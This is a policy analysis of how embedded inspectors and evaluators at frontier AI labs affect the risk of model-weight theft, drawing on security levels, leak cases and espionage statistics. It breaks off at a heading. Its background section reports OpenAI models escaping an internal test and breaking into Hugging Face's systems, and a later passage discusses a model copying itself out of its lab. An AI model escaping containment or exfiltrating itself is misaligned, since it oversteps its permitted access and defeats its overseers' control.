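# Do Embedded Inspectors Make Frontier AI Labs More or Less Secure Against Theft?

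## What are embedded inspectors, and how could they affect the theft of AI models?

An embedded inspector is a government official who works inside a company for long periods to check its conduct. Such inspectors have long had offices in American nuclear power plants and large banks. In 2026, a version of this practice began at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. So far, the outsiders working inside these labs have been embedded evaluators, who come from private and non-profit organizations and work under an agreement with the company. Their access resembles an inspector's, but they have no government power.

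Both arrangements let someone outside the company judge whether it handles its technology safely. Most people who propose them are not mainly concerned with theft, but the access they ask for directly affects the risk of it. A lab's most valuable possession is a set of files that a thief can copy. Each outsider with a pass and a login is one more person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or deceive, and the outsider's employer may keep notes and reports that a hacker could steal. But an outsider who knows security may also discover that too many people can copy those files, and may have enough influence to get that fixed.

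### Model weights and their theft

A large AI model consists of software and a long list of numbers called model weights. During training, the model makes predictions on a huge body of data, and a program measures the errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them can run and alter the model with suitable hardware. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

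Labs that keep their weights private sell access to a model through servers they control, where they can refuse requests, log them or close accounts. A thief who has the weights is not subject to these controls. The thief can remove the built-in refusals with a modest amount of further training, then use the model for hacking or weapons research without being monitored. A state whose own labs trail the leaders has a further motive for theft, since a stolen model spares it much of the research and computing behind the original.

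A lab cannot make stolen weights useless to the thief, as it could a stolen password by changing it. Copying leaves the original untouched, so the lab may not learn of the theft for months, and by then further copies may be on servers in several countries. The damage is limited because running a frontier model for many users takes a great deal of specialised hardware, and because newer models soon surpass the stolen one. These limits matter little if the thief wants the model for a few operations this year.

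Labs also guard other secrets, such as their training methods. An outsider could memorise some of these in a single meeting. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers, so stealing weights always requires a way to reach a machine that holds them. An inspector who attends every meeting but can't reach such a machine mainly endangers the other secrets, although what the inspector learns about the lab's defences could still help a thief.

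### Insiders and security levels

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's premises, systems or secrets, whether or not they work for the company or intend any harm. Contractors and cleaners are insiders, and so is an embedded inspector from the first day. Some insiders steal for money or out of conviction, and others because someone has threatened their families. An honest insider can also unknowingly give a spy access if the spy steals their login or infects their laptop.

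How much harm an insider could do depends on their access. A lab can give someone an office badge and permission to query an unreleased model without letting them read the file of weights. The phrase "employee-like access", used throughout the debate, doesn't specify which employee's access is meant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the research institute GovAI, is more exact. It recommends that evaluators have access comparable to that of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend. People in those jobs work with sensitive systems every day, but whether they could steal the weights depends on the lab's controls.

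The usual scale for those controls comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each corresponds to the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
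| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

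Insiders first appear in the table at SL3, and the state services in the two rows below can also recruit them. An inspector's effect also depends on the lab's security level. A lab's baseline theft risk is the chance per year that someone steals its weights when no inspectors are present. This risk is high for a lab near SL1 or SL2, because a competent group can get in over the network without an insider's help. One more insider adds little risk to such a lab, and an inspector can find many faults. In a lab that has closed most of the remote routes, insiders account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

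### Audit, supervision and residence

Forms of oversight differ in how much access to a company they involve and how long that access lasts. In a periodic audit, the auditor arrives on an agreed date, compares the company's practice with a standard, writes a report and leaves, at which point their access can end.

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argues instead for government supervision. Under this arrangement, public servants can gather non-public information without opening a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff at all levels. They can also decide for themselves how to act on it, from giving informal advice to delaying a product launch. Wills proposes a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

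Regulators can supervise a company continuously without stationing staff there. Banking gives an idea of how many staff this takes. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors spend most of their time reading these reports, which they can do off site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, tends to station staff permanently at the banks it oversees, while British regulators mostly do not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, where much of what can go wrong is physical.

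Where inspectors work affects the risk of theft. Supervisors who work from their own offices need information to leave the company, which creates a second place to steal it from. Resident inspectors can read the same material on the company's machines and leave it there, but this means more people have passes to the building. A regime can easily end up with both problems if resident inspectors also send detailed reports off site.

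A government inspector typically enters a lab by legal right, and what the inspector learns goes to a public agency with its own networks and archives. However, the agency can use the state's system for background checks, and the law can punish an official who passes secrets on. An embedded evaluator enters by contract, and the company has a large say in the terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, tries to limit evaluators' resulting dependence on labs: labs should not own or govern the evaluating bodies, have other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on the findings. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report what they find.

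### What exists in late 2026

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic committed the company to giving a team of third-party evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, though the evaluators in his plan are private. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, followed with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both men were reacting to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Concern about what models might do, rather than about model theft, prompted both promises.

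Anthropic moved first, giving a team from METR employee-like access from October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and it had already made one short visit to each of the two companies. Its team at Anthropic has six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Researchers interviewed in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the terms much narrower than Altman's pledge. The numbers are small for now but may grow, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this work.

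The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, extends some outside scrutiny to more of the industry. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

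- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

The accord creates no new legal duties, but a meeting on 3 December added deadlines. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could also meet the December deadline without embedding an auditor, by hiring a firm that visits once a year and never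 touches a system that holds weights.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have stationed its own officials inside a frontier lab, and no bill appears to provide for it. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the White House task force that oversees the accord, but the task force's reported role is to meet the companies and agree dates with them. The closest legal texts rely on outside experts. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, according to Charnock and colleagues, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using qualified external evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for future American legislation, but the principles are only an outline so far. Direct experience of outsiders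 inside AI labs is therefore limited to a few months with private evaluators, and evidence about resident government inspectors has to come from other industries.

### The dispute over theft

Supporters of embedding argue that a handful of inspectors can hardly change the total risk at a lab where hundreds of people already work, and may lower it by finding weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators on site can examine sensitive systems under stronger physical controls than remote access would permit. Sceptics answer that a spy needs only one person, so every addition counts, and that inspectors make better targets than most employees because their job is to look into everything. Charnock and colleagues agree that people on site are likely to come across more sensitive information, sometimes by accident. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October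 2026* (2026) gives some idea of what they see. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Sceptics also object that governments leak. Wills, who favours supervision, warns that access to company information may make supervisors a target for hackers. Private bodies are vulnerable too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key gave access only to public models. The number of inspectors is a fair guide to the added risk only if a spy gains no more from an inspector than from an average employee with access to the weights, and if nothing useful to a thief leaks from the inspector's employer.

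## How easily could a frontier lab's weights be stolen today?

In late 2026, a leading intelligence service could probably steal a frontier lab's weights if it made them a priority, but an ordinary criminal group probably could not. No lab appears to claim that it can withstand a state's best efforts, and outsiders can hardly check the more modest claims labs make. Yet there seems to be no public case of anyone stealing a closed model's weights from a frontier lab's own systems. This evidence concerns labs, their staff and their suppliers, not government inspectors or private evaluators, so it describes the risk a lab faces before either arrives.

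### Routes to the weights

The RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale also lists 38 methods of stealing weights, grouped into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Most depend on remote intrusion, suppliers, physical access or people, and a capable attacker would combine several.

A remote intruder usually starts by taking over one employee's login or laptop, often with a deceptive email, and then uses it to reach other systems until they find an account with permission to read the weights. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a group with suspected links to China had sent such emails to its employees without success (Fiegerman, 2024).

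Model weights are harder to smuggle out than most secrets because the files are so large. A terabyte takes about two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A slower connection gives the company time to notice a theft in progress, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

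Suppliers give thieves more places to steal weights from, because labs rarely keep weights only on machines they own. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models with one partner, Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. Since then, both OpenAI and Anthropic have begun renting computing from several cloud companies. Technicians whom the labs neither hire nor supervise have physical access to those companies' machines.

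Smaller suppliers are also a security risk. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which pay people to rate and correct model outputs, had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could query the models but didn't obtain any weights.

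Physical access lets a thief bypass many network defences. Someone inside a data centre could attach a device to a server, or measure a chip's power use for clues about the data it is processing. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) covers such side channels and attacks on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Someone can still attack an air-gapped network by bringing in an infected device. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, probably reached the controls of Iran's uranium centrifuges this way.

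A recruited or coerced insider can shorten all of these routes. The most useful recruit can already read the weights, but others can help by plugging in a device, lending a login or explaining which alarms to avoid. AI models now also do much of the labs' internal work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes wide use of Claude Opus 4.6 in model training and security, sometimes without a human operator. An attacker who hijacks such an agent gains whatever access the company has given it. The report also considers whether a model might copy itself out of the company unprompted, as one of several forms of sabotage. It rates the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible.

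There are too few cases of weight theft to say what share each route accounts for. The nearest substitute is data on ordinary breaches. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers many industries, found that intruders first got in with stolen logins in about 22% of breaches, through software flaws in 20% and through deceptive messages in 16%. Suppliers or other third parties played a part in 30%. These figures largely reflect criminals who wanted money and chose easy victims. A state intelligence service that wants one particular company's weights will try a harder route if the easy ones fail, so insiders probably matter more in weight theft than in the average breach.

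### What thieves and leakers have taken so far

The public cases are few, and most involved something other than weights.

| Date | Case | Route | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding copies Google's files on AI chips and data centres | Employee | No |
| Early 2023 | An intruder reads an internal OpenAI discussion forum | Remote intrusion | No |
| March 2023 | Someone posts Meta's LLaMA model online | Outsider with an approved copy | Yes |
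| January 2024 | Someone posts an older Mistral model online | Employee of a customer | Yes |
| April 2026 | Contractors use Anthropic's models without permission | Supplier | No |
| September 2026 | A recording device turns up at OpenAI | Employee, allegedly | No sign of it |
| October 2026 | Cathedral reports entering Anthropic's business systems | Third-party software | No, according to Anthropic |

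Both leaks of weights came from people outside the company who had legitimate access to a copy. Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and a download link appeared on a public forum about a week after the release. Mistral, a French developer, blamed an employee of a customer that had received the model early. Neither company was guarding these files as closely as a frontier lab guards its best model, but an outsider who holds a copy can leak it however good the company's defences are. The same would be true of an inspector with a copy, though inspectors can do nearly all of their job without one.

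The Google case is the clearest example of an insider stealing undetected for a long time. Ding, a software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, according to the US Justice Department. He pasted their contents into a note-taking application on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which kept Google from noticing immediately. Meanwhile, he was building ties with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work. Google uncovered the scheme in December 2023, and in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He took documents about chips and the software that coordinates them. He could not have moved a terabyte of weights by the same method,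 but even with its resources, Google failed to detect the theft for a year and a half.

TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that around 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It used a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99, and the security team could not read its encrypted memory card. On 5 October staff found a similar recorder in a bag belonging to an engineer who had joined in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials describe an effort to capture sensitive discussions about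 OpenAI's technology but have not published a motive. OpenAI reports no indication that anyone improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

If the charge is true, the engineer used an ordinary badge to get into a room he had no permission to enter. Prosecutors say he found executives' meetings by searching an internal productivity tool. An embedded inspector would have a similar badge and probably similar calendar access. But OpenAI found the device within days of its installation, much faster than Google caught Ding.

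Cathedral, a startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, tested Anthropic's security remotely under the company's programme for outside researchers who report flaws. Its AI agents broke in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic says that they never reached weights, source code or customer conversations, and that it cut off their access on the day Cathedral reported the intrusion. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), the intrusion did expose some customer contact and account details.

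The two companies disagree about what the test proves. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. If so, the 12-hour figure covers only the easiest part, and Anthropic's own systems held. Each side has a commercial reason for its version: Cathedral, valued at $1.4 billion, sells security, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it. Either way, the test did not show how long it would take to get from the business systems to the weights. The transcripts and salary records that the agents reached would still help a spy, because they show who works on which model and who might want money.

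### How many people can reach the weights?

The argument that a few inspectors hardly matter among "hundreds of employees" does not distinguish between total staff, staff who know research secrets and staff who can copy the weights. Hundreds is too low for total staff. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a short news item, puts Anthropic at roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to the Financial Times. These figures are rough and the industry is growing fast, but both companies clearly employ thousands.

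Many of those people know something a rival would want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes research secrets as spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. The number of people who could reveal at least one valuable secret may therefore be well into the thousands. Labs try to limit that number. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to restrict some projects to approved staff, who could not discuss them with colleagues outside the group.

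No leading lab appears to publish how many people can copy its weights. The number should be much smaller than its total staff, since salespeople, lawyers and most product engineers only need to query a model. But it is hard to define because some people have indirect access. A researcher who is not allowed to download the weights may still be able to run code on a machine that has them in memory, and an administrator without access may be able to grant it. A count that leaves out these people, or staff at the cloud companies, understates the risk.

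At a lab with about 5,000 staff, a reasonable guess is that between 50 and 500 people have a practical way to copy the weights. An estimate of "hundreds" could then be right or several times too high, and the difference matters for inspectors. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic would add about 0.1% to a total staff of 5,000, but if all six could copy the weights, they would add 1.2% to a group of 500 and 12% to a group of 50. Each additional person with access is a larger proportional increase at a lab that has made itself safer by restricting access.

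In 2024 RAND recommended three steps that labs could take right away: reducing the number of people authorised to access weights, setting up programmes to detect insider threats, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. Hiring outsiders conflicts with reducing access if they need access to do their work, but a team simulating an attack can start without any.

### What security level have the labs reached?

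The leading labs don't publish independently checked ratings on RAND's scale. Anthropic has been the most specific about its defences, but it uses its own scale. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, partly to prevent theft of the weights. The company did so as a precaution, before establishing that its models needed them. Anthropic said at the time that it had more than 100 security controls in place, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers.

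The attackers that Anthropic excluded are a better guide to its security than the number of controls. Anthropic did not promise in its policy to stop state programmes that target the company specifically, and a revision in the same month also excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. The standard would therefore not cover an inspector who had lasting access to the systems that handle weights and had been recruited by a foreign intelligence service. On RAND's scale, this looks close to SL3 against outsiders and below SL3 against insiders.

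Protection also varies by model. Anthropic's February risk report lists controls against weight theft among the protections for its stronger models, and describes the protections for Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, as less extensive. An inspector's effect on the risk of theft would depend on which models they worked with.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does refer to RAND's scale. Its 2025 versions recommend about SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are recommendations for what a given capability would require, so an outsider can't tell from them which level Google has reached. OpenAI sets its own security requirements for more dangerous models and does not express them as RAND levels.

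Outside estimates are lower, but they rest on little inside information. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, placed its fictional leading lab at about SL2 and compared its security to that of a typical fast-growing technology company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that outsiders largely cannot see how labs safeguard their systems, and that most third-party assessments use only public information and products. Even in the best current audits, the auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends that auditors examine information security, including model theft, as well as the models' behaviour.

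RAND wrote in July 2026 that the measures it recommends for research secrets at the lower levels match industry practice, and that most frontier developers might already be applying them. That is too tentative to be more than mildly reassuring. The public evidence as a whole suggests that leading labs protect their best weights at somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with stronger defences in places. Someone with inside knowledge could reasonably put them higher. There is no public evidence that any of them has reached SL4, the level for stopping routine state operations.

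### The work towards SL5

RAND's 2024 report concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. SL5 is hard to reach because a lab has to use its weights while protecting them. Storing a file securely is more or less a solved problem, but a frontier model has to run on thousands of chips, answer customers' requests and be available to researchers who want to change it. Each of these uses creates a route for data to enter or leave.

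A lab at SL5 would keep its most valuable weights on an isolated network, with hardware that restricts what can leave. It would need to inspect equipment for tampering before installation and make sure that no one, including an administrator, could copy the weights alone. Much of this has to be designed into a data centre from the beginning, so a lab that waits until it needs SL5 could be years late.

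The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has been drafting designs and requirements so that labs will have the option of SL5 security when they want it. Anthropic's safety roadmap, introduced in February 2026, includes exploratory research into unusual ways to make information security much stronger. Neither effort has produced a working SL5 facility. If labs do build one, it will considerably change the problem of inspectors. A rule that no one can copy weights without a second person would restrain a recruited inspector as well as a recruited engineer, but very few people could enter the facility, and each extra entrant would need a strong reason.

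### A working figure for the baseline

The lack of a known theft sets only a loose limit on the baseline risk. If a lab has a chance *p* of losing its weights in a given year, and a theft has a chance *d* of becoming public, then the chance of seeing no public theft over *n* lab-years is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. Five companies over the four years from 2023 to 2026 give 20 lab-years.

The range of plausible risks depends on what share of thefts become public. If half do, a risk of 10% a year would produce no publicly known thefts 36% of the time. A risk of 30% would do so only 4% of the time, so it looks too high. But the share could be smaller, because states have good reason to keep a theft quiet and a victim may never find out. If only a fifth of thefts become public, a risk of 30% would produce no publicly known thefts 29% of the time, which is quite compatible with the public record.

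The record also comes partly from years when the weights were worth less and fewer states were interested in them. Some of today's most valuable weights belong to models that the public has never used. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) points to an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A state that wants to catch up in AI research would have more reason to steal such a model than any model available in 2023.

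An annual risk below 3% would mean a lab could expect to go more than thirty years between thefts at its present level of security, which is hard to believe of companies that do not claim to stop the strongest states. A baseline of about 10% a year for a leading lab, with a plausible range of 3% to 30%, fits both the lack of confirmed thefts and the limits labs acknowledge in their security. This estimate is a judgement, and a single confirmed theft would be reason to raise it.

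## How much espionage risk does each inspector add?

An inspector adds to a lab's theft risk only if a spy recruits or coerces the inspector, the inspector can then reach the weights, and the weights leave the lab before anyone notices. If *p* is the yearly chance of recruitment, *a* the chance that the recruit can reach the weights, and *u* the chance of getting them out undetected, the added risk is *p* × *a* × *u*. Relative insider risk is the theft risk one inspector adds, divided by that of an average employee with access to the weights. It is therefore the product of three ratios:

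R = (*p* inspector / *p* employee) × (*a* inspector / *a* employee) × (*u* inspector / *u* employee)

Because the ratios multiply, a low one can offset a high one. An inspector who is five times as likely as an engineer to become a spy, but a tenth as likely to be able to reach the weights, adds half as much risk as the engineer.

No public data exists on any of these factors for outsiders inside AI labs. The best substitute is the record of Americans with security clearances, few of whom were inspectors. A few cases involving weapons inspectors and government officials help check it.

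### How often people with clearances spy

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans known from public sources to have committed espionage-related offences. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that researches why trusted people betray secrets. The 209 include people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, as well as those who spied for foreign governments. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 held a security clearance at the time.

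To turn this into a rate, we need the number of people with clearances, which the US government began officially counting only in 2010. The congressional audit office put it at about 3.2 million for fiscal 1993, excluding the CIA (GAO 1994). As late as 2009, no accurate tally existed anywhere in government, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and had fallen to 4.25 million by October 2015, according to the *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). If the average was 4 million over the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, that gives 104 million person-years and a rate of about 0.36 known offenders per million cleared people per year, or one in 2.8 million.

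| Cleared Americans | Known offenders | Person-years (millions) | Rate per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began 1980–1989 | 50 | 35 | 1.4 |
| Began 1990–2015 | 37 | 104 | 0.36 |
| – with Top Secret clearance | 26 | 33 | 0.8 |
| – with a lower clearance | 11 | 71 | 0.15 |

The 1980s row assumes an average of 3.5 million clearances, close to the 3.2 million that GAO's *Information Security* (1989) gives for the end of 1987. The last two rows assume that the 2015 split between clearance levels held throughout.

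People with the highest clearances were identified as spies about five times as often as those with lower ones, despite stricter background checks. They have more to sell and foreign intelligence services are keener to recruit them, though investigators may also watch them more closely. Opportunity also seems to matter when cleared people are compared with everyone else. The Cato Institute (2021) put the yearly chance that a native-born American spied and was identified at about one in 13.1 million. The rate for cleared people was nearly five times as high.

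The true rates must be higher. Herbig notes that some cases have never become public and others remain undiscovered. Discovery can also take decades. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years, and the FBI only began looking for a spy in the department in 2006. An equally careful spy who started in 2010 would be missing from a count that ends in 2015. If investigators eventually expose one spy in ten, the rate since 1990 is about 3.6 per million. However, the count of known offenders includes failed attempts as well as successful thefts, since the authorities stopped 28% of the post-1990 group before they passed anything on.

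These rates don't apply directly to a frontier lab. At 0.36 known spies per million person-years, a lab where 500 people could copy the weights would produce one about every 5,500 years. But most people with clearances are soldiers and officials whose secrets would interest few buyers, while everyone with access to a lab's best weights has something that several states want. OpenAI and Anthropic together have had perhaps 20,000 person-years of employment since the start of 2023. If the charge against the OpenAI engineer arrested in October is true, and he was working for someone else, that one case gives a rate of 50 per million, more than a hundred times the rate for cleared people. One unproven case is very weak evidence, but it suggests that the clearance data is more useful for comparing kinds of people than for estimating how many spies a lab has.

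### Recruiting an inspector

Spies would probably approach inspectors more often than they approach most lab employees. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), from an American association of intelligence and security professionals, describes aggressive targeting of organisations that develop AI, aimed at government staff and contractors as well as company employees. By recruiting one inspector who visits several labs, a spy could get information on all of them. Inspectors may also be easier to identify, because labs and their overseers announce inspection arrangements to win public trust.

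But foreign services start only a minority of known cases. According to Heuer, a researcher at a US government security centre, about 75% of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over a twenty-year period had volunteered or been recruited by a close friend who had volunteered. He notes that a foreign buyer has to search in secret for one of the few people willing to sell. Herbig's more recent figures are similar. Of 66 offenders since 1990, 39 volunteered, friends or relatives recruited 11, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16.

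Foreign services start only 24% of recorded espionage cases, which limits how much extra targeting can matter. If services approached inspectors five times as often as employees, with the same success rate, and inspectors were no more likely to volunteer, the cases that services start would grow fivefold and the rest would stay the same. Inspectors would then become spies about twice as often as employees. Professionally run agents may be better at avoiding arrest, in which case services start more than 24% of all cases. If the true share is half, inspectors would become spies three times as often as employees.

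Lower pay could make an inspector more willing to sell secrets. The main US government pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while technical staff at leading labs often earn several times as much. Non-profit evaluators can pay more than the government but can't offer shares in a lab. Owning shares may discourage theft, since an engineer with millions of dollars in stock would lose a lot if a theft damaged the company. Conflict-of-interest rules generally forbid inspectors from owning lab shares, so they usually lack this financial reason not to steal.

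Money was the sole or primary motive for 25 of the 67 people in Herbig's post-1990 group, and divided loyalties for 24. If lower pay doubled the number who spied mainly for money, the overall rate would rise by 37%. Of the spies whose payments are known, 68% received nothing, and no one who began after 1990 is known to have made $1 million. A state could afford to offer far more for a frontier model, so money may tempt more people at labs than it did in this group. Coercion was rare and was nobody's main motive after 1980, but the database covers American citizens, so it may be a poor guide to the risk for employees whose families live under a hostile government.

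A government inspector would usually hold a security clearance, which many lab employees don't have. In 2015 the CIA denied clearances to 8.5% of new applicants and the National Security Agency denied them to 6.1%, according to ODNI. Rejecting the CIA's 8.5% cut the total risk by about half if those applicants were ten times as likely to spy as the rest, but made little difference if they were only twice as likely. Private evaluators can't issue clearances to their own staff, so they would need a government agency to sponsor those employees.

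Working under contract may itself be a mild risk factor. Contractors made up about a fifth of Americans with clearances in 2015, but nearly a third (14 of 45) of the post-1990 offenders who worked for the government, the armed forces or a contractor. The comparison is rough, because the numbers are small and some of these offenders held no clearance, but it is no evidence that contractors are several times as dangerous as regular staff.

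### What a recruited inspector could reach

An employee with access to the weights can copy them, but an inspector seldom needs that access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to study a model's internal activity through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. An evaluator using such an interface may still be able to work out the model's size and some of its design by analysing the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. That information would interest a competitor but would not let anyone run the model.

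People without access to secrets can still help those with access steal them. Of the 62 offenders across Herbig's three periods who held no clearance when they began spying, 21 got secrets through an accomplice with access, the most common route. Marta Velazquez, a lawyer at several US government agencies, did some of her greatest damage by spotting and recruiting Ana Montes, who became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years.

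An inspector would be well placed to do the same. The job involves interviewing staff at all levels, including those unhappy with the company, and learning who can approve a transfer of weights. A spy could use that knowledge to choose an engineer to bribe, without the inspector ever needing to touch a restricted machine.

Inspectors who assess a lab's security also learn how it could be defeated. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that outside reviewers may see details of suppliers, security systems and internal procedures that would help someone find weaknesses. They cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. That is a small number across all public companies, but it includes only known incidents, and most third parties are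 not reviewers.

Their main example, the 2019 theft of data from the bank Capital One, is weaker. They attribute it to an Amazon insider who found the flaw during a compliance review, but the hacker, Paige Thompson, had left Amazon about three years earlier and found the flaw by scanning the accounts of Amazon's cloud customers. The case shows what a former insider can do with technical knowledge, but it is not evidence that reviewers steal from the companies they review.

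### Getting the weights out

INSA (2021) points out that a trusted partner's legitimate access can disguise what the partner is really doing, and this applies especially to inspectors. If an engineer starts reading about the alarms on another team's system, a security officer may ask why. An inspector can open the same documents, ask how the alarms work and request a list of people with special permissions, all as part of the job. Software that flags unusual behaviour will either raise constant false alarms about inspectors or learn to ignore what they do.

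Inspectors' independence makes them harder to monitor. They need to discuss their findings without the lab listening, so they may have their own laptops and encrypted channels to their employer. The lab may have no right to search inspectors' devices, even if it can search every employee's.

No part of an inspector's job requires taking a terabyte of data out of the building. Limits on data transfers apply to inspectors as much as to engineers, and a large transfer from an inspector's account would stand out more because an inspector would have no innocent reason to make one, whereas an engineer might move weights between data centres every week. Inspectors who use only the lab's machines, in rooms where staff can see them, may find it harder to remove anything than the average employee.

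In the clearance data, offenders were often not caught early. Of the known offenders since 1990, 72% passed something on, and at least half kept going for a year or longer. Most took documents, which are much smaller than a frontier model. Brian Orr, an Air Force computer engineer with a Top Secret clearance, lost his access in 2011 and left with training materials and technical data about the network that controls military satellites. He later sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a Chinese buyer. An inspector whose posting ends badly could similarly take and sell notes on a lab's defences, but not the weights unless they had already been copied.

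### Officials and inspectors who spied

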